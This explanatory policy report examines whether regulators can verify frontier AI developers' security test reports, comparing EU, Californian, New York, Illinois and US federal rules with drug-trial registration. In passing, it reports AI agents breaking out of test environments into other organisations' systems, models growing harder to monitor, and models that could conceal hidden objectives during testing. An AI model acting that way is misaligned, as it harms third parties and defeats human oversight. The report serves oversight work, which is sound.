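# Can governments verify the security testing of frontier AI models?

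## What is tested, what is reported, and what it means to verify it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Current examples, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, can write software, answer research questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Lawmakers usually define the category by the amount of computing used in training. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a position paper on how outsiders could check companies' published safety claims, uses the same figure as one of its two thresholds for "frontier". The company that trains a model is called its developer.

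Several jurisdictions now require, or are moving to require, developers to test frontier models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards and to report the results. Usually the developer tests its own model and writes the report, with a release date approaching. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this a structural conflict of interest and mentions pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), from an expert group that advised the state's governor, took "trust but verify" as its motto. It called for companies to publish more about their systems and for independent parties to check the safety claims. Verification covers several different jobs, and a government could do one of them well while neglecting the rest.

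### Three kinds of security test

Tests for dangerous abilities measure whether a model could do serious harm. The newest public example is the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The institute, a research organisation inside a British ministry, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy without planting a way in, then had OpenAI's models try to break into it without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on all twelve attempts, at a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The testers had switched off the safeguards that normally limit the model's help with hacking, so these results measure raw ability, whereas a member of the public would also have to get past the safeguards.

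Safeguards are the refusal training and filters that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, and testers attack them to find out how well they work. SecureBio, which studies biological misuse, describes one such test in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It asked an early variant of the model, with its outer filters off, for help in evading screening, and the model rarely refused. SecureBio told OpenAI, and the next variant refused every request. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to reliably persuade each of four models to assist an attack. Two models resisted, and the other two could be persuaded for under $300 each.

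A developer can do well on both counts and still have its model stolen. Anyone who copies the weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without its safeguards. Tests of protection against theft examine networks, buildings and staff permissions more than the model's behaviour. For example, a hired team might start with an ordinary employee's password and try to copy the weights to a machine outside the company. The result would be how far they got and how long the company took to notice. Brundage and colleagues group sabotage and unauthorised use of computing power with theft of the weights.

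### From test run to test report

Every figure about a model's abilities is based on individual runs. In each run, a tester gives the model a goal, some tools and a budget of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and software records a transcript while the model works. A person or a program then marks the run as a success or a failure. Testers repeat this many times because a model that fails on one try may succeed on the next.

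The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes its method unusually fully. The institute measures the length of each task in its hacking suite by the time a human expert would need. It timed real experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the others. It caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, calculates success rates, and uses them to estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. To get error bars, it resamples the tasks and runs a thousand times, recalculating the estimate each time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, the estimate is 16 minutes. The results depend heavily on the token cap. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate a figure for them.

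A developer then has to judge whether its test results reach the danger levels in its safety framework, the document in which it states which risks it tests for and how it will respond to the results. It records this judgment in the test report, which companies commonly call a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on biological, hacking and self-improvement abilities, on safeguards, and on the company's internal use of the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also has sections on evaluations by outside bodies.

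Companies do not release most of the evidence from their security testing. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* gives a typical one-line claim, that a model "poses low risk to critical infrastructure per our evaluation". To check it, a reader would need to know the test's scope, method and scoring criteria, and the scorers' qualifications. The reader usually gets a vague account of the method from testers who all work for the company.

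### Four questions inside the word "verified"

Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true. A test report contains several claims, some of them only implied, and one can be false while the others are true.

Suppose a developer called Tarn reports that it ran its new model forty times against a simulated company network, with good tools and a generous token budget, and that the model never reached the target. Tarn concludes that the model would succeed at attacks of this kind less than one time in ten, which is below its own danger threshold, and releases it. The arithmetic is sound, because if the true rate were one in ten and the runs were independent, forty failures in a row would happen only about 1.5 per cent of the time (0.9 to the power of 40).

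Tarn's report is accurate if Tarn ran the tests it reported and got those results. Suppose the transcripts contain five successes that a scoring program marked as failures because the model reached the target by an unexpected route. The report is then inaccurate, even though Tarn left nothing out, tested the model it released, and used a test that would have supported its conclusion if the count had been right. A wrong count can be an honest mistake or a lie, and an outsider who reads the transcripts will find it either way.

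Suppose now that the forty failures are real, but that Tarn also ran an equally sound test on another network, where the model got in on half its attempts, and did not mention it. Each statement about the forty runs is true, but the report is incomplete. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder version, in which developers report only the results they got with safeguards switched on, so a system looks less dangerous than it would be if somebody got round them. A developer that wants to mislead has little reason to falsify a figure when it can leave out a test instead. The omission is also harder to catch, because the checker has to notice something that is missing from the documents.

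Identity means that the model Tarn tested is the one people are using. Suppose Tarn ran its forty honest tests in February on a checkpoint, a saved snapshot of the model, then trained the model for another month and released the result. The two versions can differ a lot. When the AI Security Institute tested a newer checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it completed a simulated attack that no earlier model had finished, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Even models with the same weights can behave differently. SecureBio tested variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that shared one checkpoint and differed only in their safeguard settings. One variant rarely refused, while the production versions always did. Two models therefore count as the same only if their filters, tools and instructions also match.

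The remaining question is validity, which is whether the test can show what Tarn concludes from it. Here the forty failures are genuine, Tarn has left nothing out, and the model is the released one. Tarn openly states its token budget and calls it "generous", but the budget was tight for this kind of task, and the model kept running out of tokens halfway through. The failures therefore reflect the budget, not necessarily what the model can do. Real tests face this problem too. The AI Security Institute allows up to 100 million tokens on its simulated networks and finds that performance would probably still improve with more.

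Successful results also have limits. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists those of the Zero Energy result: no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. Twelve successes out of twelve are therefore strong evidence that the model can find its own way through a hardened network, but they don't show whether it could do so unnoticed. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting tests, would make such limits easier to spot. It has fields for what a test measures, what claim the result should support, and whether the testers registered their design before they built the test.

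Behavioural tests cannot verify some claims about a model. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, accept that these tests can show that a model has an ability. They argue that the tests cannot show that it has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one.

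### What an outsider has to see

An outsider's access determines how many of these questions they can answer. Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: what the outsider may do with the model, what the developer discloses about it, and how much time the outsider gets.

With black-box access, an outsider sends the model requests and reads its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning or with safeguards turned off. Grey-box access adds some internal values, such as the probability of each possible next word, and lets the outsider train the model further on their own data, which can bring out abilities that prompting misses. White-box access covers all the model's internal activity. One paper combines these types of access with increasing amounts of information to define three levels, AL1 to AL3, and suggests that they match the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's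 code of practice for AI developers. At AL1, the information may be little more than a yes or no. For example, METR, a research non-profit that tests models, once received a statement from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. At AL3, the developer hands over full internal test reports and transcripts.

Embedded assessment goes further, placing outsiders inside the company with access like an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that developers start hosting such teams now, and proposes that broader versions examine how a company protects its model weights.

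Charnock and colleagues did not sort their levels by the four questions, but what each level contains settles most of the answer.

| Access | Accuracy | Completeness | Identity | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1: black-box, minimal information | Roughly, by running similar tests | Developer's word | Weakly, by comparing answers with the public version's | Can show that an ability is present |
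| AL2: grey-box, method and sample sizes | Better, by repeating the test on the same terms | Developer's word | Somewhat better, with internal values and deployment settings to compare | Better estimate of the most the model can do |
| AL3: white-box, full reports and transcripts | Directly, from the records | Only within the records supplied | Well, if the outsider can also examine the released system | Strongest, though still short of proving absence |
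| Embedded: inside the company | Directly | Best available, by comparing records from different sources | Directly, from deployment records | Depends on access to the model as well |

The completeness column improves much later than the others because an outsider could inspect every weight in Tarn's model and learn nothing about a test that Tarn ran and then dropped. Evidence of that test is in computing bills, job logs and the memories of staff, so checking completeness requires access to the company. Brundage and colleagues include such sources in their list of what auditors might see, along with a comparison of the computing a developer declares and the computing recorded in its logs.

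In practice, outside evaluators get less than the highest levels of access, and only briefly. The EU code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, fifteen weekdays counting both ends, and it received new configurations during that time. Developers have reasons to limit access, since deep access can expose trade secrets or help an attacker, although Charnock and colleagues think that on-site work and controlled interfaces can manage most of that risk. Seth and Sankarapu compared seven governance instruments with the access that outside evaluators routinely get, and found that for none of them was this access enough to verify every claim the instrument relies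 on.

### Who checks, and how sure they can be

Regulators, evaluators and auditors do this work. A regulator has legal power over developers and can demand documents and punish false ones. An evaluator runs tests on models or company systems, and may be public or private. SecureBio is a private evaluator. The AI Security Institute is a public one, and is not a regulator even though it is part of a ministry. An auditor checks a developer's claims and conduct against a stated standard, and may run few or no tests of its own. In Tarn's case, an evaluator would attack the network again with the same model, an auditor would check the logs to see whether Tarn had followed its own safety framework, and a regulator could make Tarn open the logs to both. One organisation can have more than one of these roles, which is convenient for a small government but makes it easy to mistake a test for an audit.

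None of them will give certainty. Financial auditors distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance, and Brundage and colleagues extend the idea to AI with a scale of four assurance levels. They consider the top two not yet feasible. The most demanding standard they describe, "treaty-grade" verification, would hold up even if the company took every chance to deceive. A regulator that calls a report "verified" without stating its degree of confidence, or which of the four questions it checked, risks what auditors call an expectations gap, in which the public believes more was checked than actually was.

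The public may also take verification to mean that the model is safe, which is a separate judgement. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking, the highest tier in its framework, and Constantin reports that the institute's Zero Energy runs supported the rating. The outside check therefore supported a claim that the model is dangerous. According to Thesis9, OpenAI released it with tighter safeguards on higher-risk requests and extra vetting for users who want broader access. Whether those measures are enough depends on how much risk is acceptable, which even a fully correct system card would not settle.

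## What the laws require and what powers to check they give

The European Union, three American states and the US federal government have made rules for frontier models. The rules differ most in what a regulator can do after a developer submits its report. The European Commission can demand more documents and test the model itself. Illinois will require developers to hire an outside auditor every year. California relies on publication and penalties for false statements, while the federal government runs its own hacking tests on models that developers volunteer. Unlike China's rules for public chatbots, none of these regimes requires a government filing before every release.

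| Regime | Mandatory? | What the developer provides | Means of verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, with enforcement since August 2026 | Documentation, test results and incident reports | Document requests, and tests by the Commission with access up to an employee's |
| California, SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | Published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments; incident reports | No routine check; false statements are illegal |
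| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Yes, from January 2027 | Published safety framework; incident reports | A state office assesses developers; no required audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, with framework and audit duties from 2028 | Published safety framework | Yearly independent audit against the developer's own framework |
| US reporting duty under the Defense Production Act | Yes, until January 2025 | Training plans, security measures and test results | Power to subpoena records and inspect premises |
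| US Executive Order 14409 | No | Early access to the model | Classified government tests of hacking ability |

### The European Union

The AI Act calls a frontier model a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is one. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to test it with up-to-date methods, including documented attempts to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce the large-scale risks the model poses in the EU, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on.

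Article 55 does not require any particular test or set a pass mark. A voluntary Code of Practice provides much of the detail. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer writes a safety framework and sends a report on each model, with test results, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the code by May and that Meta had not. The Commission has said it will trust signatories more, and will send other developers more requests and expect more detailed answers. That may be a reasonable way to use a small staff, but signing the code is not evidence that a developer's test reports are accurate.

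Checking starts with Article 91, which lets the AI Office demand technical documentation, model reports and other material. Christoph notes that a developer can be fined for an incomplete or misleading answer. The AI Office could therefore ask a developer to list every security test it ran on a model, and the developer could be fined for leaving one out.

The AI Office can also test a model. The legal text, on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, allows this when documents are not enough to judge whether a developer has complied. It also allows testing to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a formal warning from the scientific panel of independent experts. The AI Office must first consult a board of member states' representatives. It may also begin with a "structured dialogue", in which the developer explains its internal testing and safeguards.

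Article 92 mentions access through APIs (the connections that let one program send requests to another) and source code, but does not specify how deep the access may go. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for the weights and for the infrastructure that hosts the model, and lets its testers inspect and change the model's internal state while they use it. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also set minimum connection speeds, which would stop a developer from supplying access too slow to be useful.

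The same regulation lets the Commission require a developer to switch off any logging that would record the testers' work. Without that power, a developer could read the regulator's test questions and train later versions of the model to pass them.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider who owns and manages the expert's organisation, and any contracts the expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object if it thinks an expert fails the criteria. These rules protect independence but could rule out some of the few people who can do the work, because evaluators often learn it on contracts with developers.

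Neither Article 92 nor the regulation gives officials a right to enter a company's offices. The Commission has that right in competition cases and under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

The gap matters most for completeness. Tarn, the imaginary developer, reported forty failed attacks but left out a test on a second network that went much worse. If the Commission doubted the forty failures, it could request the transcripts and then repeat the attack with a bigger token budget, which would largely settle accuracy and validity. The Commission could also ask for the job logs and computing bills that would reveal the missing test, but it would rely on Tarn's staff to find and send them. Article 92 gives the Commission access to the model, but it is much less clear that the article would let an official search the company's other records.

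The AI Office has had its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 and has mostly used them to request information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for developers of systemic-risk models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the subjects included how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reported that dozens of companies received requests, although Euractiv's account suggests that many were about copyright.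 A developer that ignores a first request risks a fine only after the Commission has sent another.

In October the Commission requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. It later asked for more, including information on reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). By early December it was still assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information". The Commission has therefore not publicly used its power to test a model in the two most prominent cases so far.

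Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises the question of whether the AI Act, which exempts research, covers models that escape during testing. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment, but Stanciuc notes that legal experts questioned this in October. The answer could affect ordinary verification as well, because developers do much of their security testing before release. If the exemption is broad, a developer might argue that the Commission can examine its finished report but not how it ran the tests.

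In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others object that the EU's most demanding duties for developers depend on the developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results. Much of the legal power to do this already exists, so their complaint is mainly about whether the Commission has the means to use it.

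### California

California's SB 53 covers fewer models than the EU's rules. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, the threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure, and any later training of an existing model counts towards the total. The main duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law is concerned with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

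A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. When the developer releases a model, it must also publish, in a system card or elsewhere, summaries of its risk assessments under the framework, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of risks from its internal use of its models.

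The law does not specify which tests a developer must run. The summaries have to cover only assessments "conducted pursuant to" the developer's own framework. If Tarn's framework did not call for the test on the second network, Tarn could leave that test out of the summary without breaking that rule.

Tarn might still break another rule. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a report of forty failures that hid a much worse result could well count as misleading. Tarn's defence would be that its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. That defence would be weak if staff had discussed the missing result and decided to leave it out, but someone outside the company would first have to learn that the test existed.

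Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The clause on unauthorised access requires a developer to tell the state about the theft of a model's weights only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury, however dangerous the model is.

The sections that set out these duties do not give any state body the power to inspect a company, test a model or order an audit. The attorney general can sue over violations and seek up to $1 million for each one. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly audits by independent assessors, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. *California's SB 53*, from the privacy think tank FPF, lists these audits among the provisions that the legislature left out of the later bill.

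### The dispute over SB 53

Critics say this leaves the state with no regular way of finding out whether a report is true. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI, made the case in November 2025, when it was arguing against SB 53 as a model for federal law. It called the law a good first step, but expected enforcement to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, which would catch only fairly egregious cases. ARI also objected that the law sets no minimum standard. A company could publish a framework that commits it to almost nothing, or drop a commitment by publishing a new version. (It would have to publish a justification too, within 30 days.)

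Defenders of SB 53 describe it as "trust but verify", the motto of the California report by Bommasani and colleagues. They include Ziosi et al. (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*. They argue that AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policy, but that waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Because companies have most of the technical expertise, the law lets them design their own risk management but requires them to disclose it, and it gives government bodies powers to verify their claims.

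ARI quotes the same California report against the law, because the report also warned that transparency alone is insufficient and that independent verification is necessary. The critics are right about the text of the law. California receives summaries and can punish a false one, but the law does not require developers to show anyone the transcripts behind their figures. Ziosi et al. partly accept this when they write that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

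The law's defenders can fairly say that it gives the state more means of checking developers than voluntary system cards did. A developer now takes a legal risk when it publishes a misleading safety claim. If it blacks out part of a document to protect trade secrets or security, it must describe and justify the redaction and keep the unredacted version for five years. SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. That could matter more than it first appears, because an employee may be the only person able to tell the state about a missing test like Tarn's. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish yearly figures on employees' reports and the Office of Emergency Services must publish them on incidents, so there will soon be some evidence of how often the state receives such reports.

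The Carnegie paper also points to choices that California has yet to make, such as how detailed a framework should be. A detailed framework would help, since it is easier to prove that a company broke a specific promise than a vague one. But it would not give officials access to the company's records, and without an audit or a power to inspect, the state would still depend on tips.

### New York and Illinois

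New York's legislature initially passed a tougher law than California's. The original RAISE Act prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. It also required audits, but that requirement was removed during months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry, according to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026).

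The amended version is closer to SB 53. When Governor Kathy Hochul announced the agreement in December 2025, her office said large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. The agreement also created an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services to assess the developers and report every year. How much the office checks will depend on what "assess" means in practice. The department has long experience examining banks and insurers, but an assessment could be limited to reading what the companies publish.

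Illinois kept an audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect in January 2027. Starting in 2028, leading developers will have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and pay an independent auditor each year to confirm that they follow it. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill.

The auditor compares the company's conduct with the company's own framework, and does not have to measure what a model can do or decide whether the safeguards are good enough. Suppose Tarn's framework promises to attack two simulated networks before each release and publish both results. If Tarn left one out, an auditor who read the test records would have a good chance of finding out. If the framework only promised "appropriate testing", the same auditor could read the same records and find no breach. NYU Stern gives a real example of wording that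 nobody can usefully audit: a company's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input".

This gives developers a reason to promise less, because a company with a precise framework is more likely to fail its audit than a company with a vague one. The state or the company's customers could counter that by pushing for precision. Illinois's emergency management agency could issue guidance on what makes an audit adequate, but NYU Stern expects that guidance to be non-binding.

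Three technology trade groups, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, opposed SB 315 because there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or accepted safety standards. NYU Stern calls this argument weak, since the 2028 start leaves time to develop them and the law creates a reason to do so. The delay helps, but SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and somebody still has to write those standards for frontier AI and get them accepted. The first audits could vary a lot in quality, so a regulator should not treat them all as equally strong evidence.

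### The US federal government

The federal government once required some AI developers to report their security test results. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, imposed the requirement under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected their model weights, and the results of their security tests. Reporting began in early 2024, and that September the department proposed a rule that would have made it quarterly.

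In law, the government had strong powers to check compliance with this duty, because the Defense Production Act allowed it to subpoena records and inspect premises. But the Commerce Department never finished the quarterly reporting rule, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, instead asks developers to let the government test their models for hacking ability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains the procedure. National security officials build a classified set of tests, and a model that reaches a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for access to the model up to 30 days before its first release to "trusted partners", companies that get the model early, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

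Testing a model directly avoids some of the problems with checking a report. If Tarn gave the government its model, officials could measure how well the model attacks networks, regardless of what Tarn had published. But these tests would not cover biological misuse or how well Tarn protects its weights, and Tarn could decline to take part.

Outsiders cannot check the government's tests either. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and the Federation of American Scientists argues that nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors. Several already hold defence contracts and have secure facilities, and they do not depend on developers for money. The government would still make the final decisions. The extra step would take time, which could be a problem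 with only 30 days available.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House finished the testing framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and it was unclear which models it covered or who was allowed to read it. It was also unclear whether a participating developer may share its models with foreign governments. If it may not, an American company could have trouble complying when the European Commission demands access to the same model under Article 92.

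Conner calls the system "de facto" licensing, although it is labelled voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Export controls let the government stop a company from supplying a model, but they don't let it check whether the company's test reports are true. Still, a developer that has seen a competitor forced to withdraw its models has a strong reason to agree when the government asks for early access.

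## Checking that no result was left out, and the lesson of drug trials

A regulator that doubts a reported result can ask for the transcripts and count again, but it can't ask about a result it doesn't know exists. An official could read the transcripts of all forty failed attacks that Tarn, the imaginary developer, reported and find every one genuine without learning that Tarn had left out the results from a second network.

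Leaving results out also changes what the reported ones mean. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 1.5 per cent chance of failing all forty runs in a single batch. If Tarn ran twenty such batches, the chance that at least one contained no successes would be about 26 per cent (1 − 0.985^20). If Tarn then reported only that batch, it would not have falsified anything, but its evidence would be far weaker than it looked.

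To catch this, a regulator needs some trace of a test that exists whether or not the developer reports the result.

### Where an unreported test leaves traces

The earliest record a test can leave is its plan. Before running a test, the developer registers with the regulator which model it will test, on what task, with how many runs and tokens, how it will score the runs, and what result would count as dangerous. The developer must then report a result for every registered test or explain why there is none, so the regulator can see if one is missing. Registration also makes it harder to change the criteria after seeing results, for instance by deciding halfway through that only a complete takeover of the network counts as a success.

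The plan doesn't have to be public, which matters because published test questions can end up in training data. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers describe current and upcoming training runs only to governments and share the results of safety tests more widely. A regulator with a list of upcoming models would at least know which ones to ask about.

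But a developer could run a test quietly and register it only if the result was good. The regulator therefore also needs a record of when runs happened, which a tamper-evident log can provide. For each run, software writes an entry that includes a short fingerprint, called a hash, computed from the contents of the previous entry. If someone later deletes entry 212, the fingerprint in entry 213 no longer matches the entry before it. The developer could still recompute all the later fingerprints to hide the deletion, so it also sends the latest fingerprint to the regulator every day. The recomputed fingerprints would not match the ones the regulator already holds.

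Such a log shows that nobody removed a run after the software recorded it, but not that the software recorded every run. To show that too, the system that starts jobs on the company's computers has to do the logging, so that a tester cannot run the model without creating an entry.

Records can be checked only if the developer keeps them, so a useful retention rule specifies what the developer must keep, for how long, and from what date. Storage cost is a weak reason to delete transcripts. Forty runs at 100 million tokens each, the most that the AI Security Institute allows on its simulated networks, produce roughly 16 gigabytes of text, which would fit on a phone. Screenshots and saved copies of the test computers take more space, so a rule could set a shorter retention period for them.

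Computing and billing records are harder to fake because people such as finance staff and cloud suppliers also depend on them. The comparison with declared computing that Brundage and colleagues suggest would work well for finding a large unreported training run, but it would be unlikely to reveal Tarn's second network if the regulator saw only totals. At the institute's median of $168 per Zero Energy attempt, another forty runs would cost less than $7,000, too little to notice in a frontier developer's accounts. The regulator would need records of individual jobs, showing which model ran, when, and who started it.

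Raw transcripts are mainly a check on accuracy, but they can also reveal an omission if the runs are numbered. If the transcripts of forty reported runs have numbers ranging from 1 to 95, an official can ask about the other 55. The explanation may be innocent, such as a crashed server.

These records are most useful together, because a developer would have to alter all of them consistently to hide a test. Employees may also know about the hidden test, which is one reason to protect whistleblowers.

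### Faked studies and the rules that followed

Drug regulators have dealt with both false results and missing ones, and researchers have measured how well the remedies worked.

The best-known case of false results is Industrial Bio-Test, an Illinois laboratory that was one of the largest in the United States testing drugs, pesticides and other chemicals on animals for their manufacturers. In 1976 a scientist at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, became suspicious of one of its rat studies. Investigators found that staff had invented data and replaced animals that died without disclosing it. In 1983 a jury convicted three former officials of fraud.

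The FDA had been relying on finished reports, and a well-written report of an invented study looks like a report of a real one. Its 1978 good-laboratory-practice rules therefore govern how a laboratory works. The laboratory must have a written protocol before a study starts, and a quality-assurance unit separate from the people doing the study must inspect the work. The laboratory must also keep its raw data, let FDA inspectors in, and maintain a master schedule of every study it conducts under the rules, listed by the substance tested and showing each study's status. An inspector can compare that schedule with what the company submitted. None of the American state laws on frontier AI requires an equivalent list of tests.

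A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States generally has to send the FDA its protocol first. When it applies for approval, it submits the results along with data on individual patients, and FDA statisticians can redo the analysis. Inspectors also visit hospitals and clinics to compare the submitted data with patients' records.

The health department's inspector general estimated in 2007 that the FDA had inspected only about 1 per cent of trial sites between 2000 and 2005. The figure is an estimate partly because the FDA had no complete list of trials and sites. Inspectors concentrate on sites that matter to an approval decision, so 1 per cent understates how closely the FDA examines the trials it relies on. Even so, inspections alone are unlikely to keep the FDA's files complete. The files are more likely to be complete because a company needs the agency's approval,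 and the agency usually has the protocol before anyone knows the result.

### What the journals left out

The FDA's files let researchers compare what drug companies told the regulator with what doctors could read. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) did this for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. They took the FDA's verdict on each trial and searched the medical literature for a matching article.

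The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were not published, 11 were published in a form that the researchers thought conveyed a positive result, and only three were published with results that matched the FDA's judgment. A doctor who read everything would have found 51 trials, of which 48, or 94 per cent, were apparently successful. The FDA had judged only 51 per cent of all 74 trials positive. The published articles also made the drugs look 32 per cent more effective overall than the full data did.

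The study could not establish whether companies had not submitted the articles or journals had rejected them. The gap is not always so wide. *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* made a similar comparison of 24 trials and found mixed evidence. Four trials were missing from the literature, and none of them favoured the drug, but the link between a trial's result and its publication was not statistically significant. But *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of many kinds of evidence, found examples of reporting bias across 40 medical conditions.

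These comparisons work only if the FDA's files are complete. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* explains that the files can be trusted because registration with the agency reveals a trial whether or not anyone publishes it. A trial that a company ran abroad and hid from the FDA would be missing from both sides of the comparison, so the true gap could be larger.

The regulator and the public saw different evidence about the same drugs. This matters for AI because California's law mostly gives officials the published version of the evidence.

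### Which failures registration cured

From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish trials that researchers had not registered in advance. In 2007, the FDA Amendments Act legally required researchers to register many trials and post their results. According to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, researchers must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post a summary of the results within 12 months of the trial's main completion date.

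The improvement was large for trials that companies used to win approval. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compared 101 trials of psychiatric and neurological drugs from before the law applied with 41 from after. The share on the public registry rose from 64 to 100 per cent, and the share with results there rose from 10 to 100 per cent. Before the law, 17 of 29 unsuccessful trials were either missing from the journals or misleadingly described in them, compared with one of six afterwards. The pattern is encouraging, although six is a small number and other things changed in those years too.

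Reporting of antidepressant trials improved less. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the earlier study with 30 trials of four newer drugs. Journal articles matched the FDA's verdict for all 15 positive trials but for only seven of the 15 negative ones, or 47 per cent, up from 11 per cent for the older drugs. Five of the unpublished trials tested vilazodone, and none of the five had a public registry number. Their sponsors may have run them before anyone expected registration.

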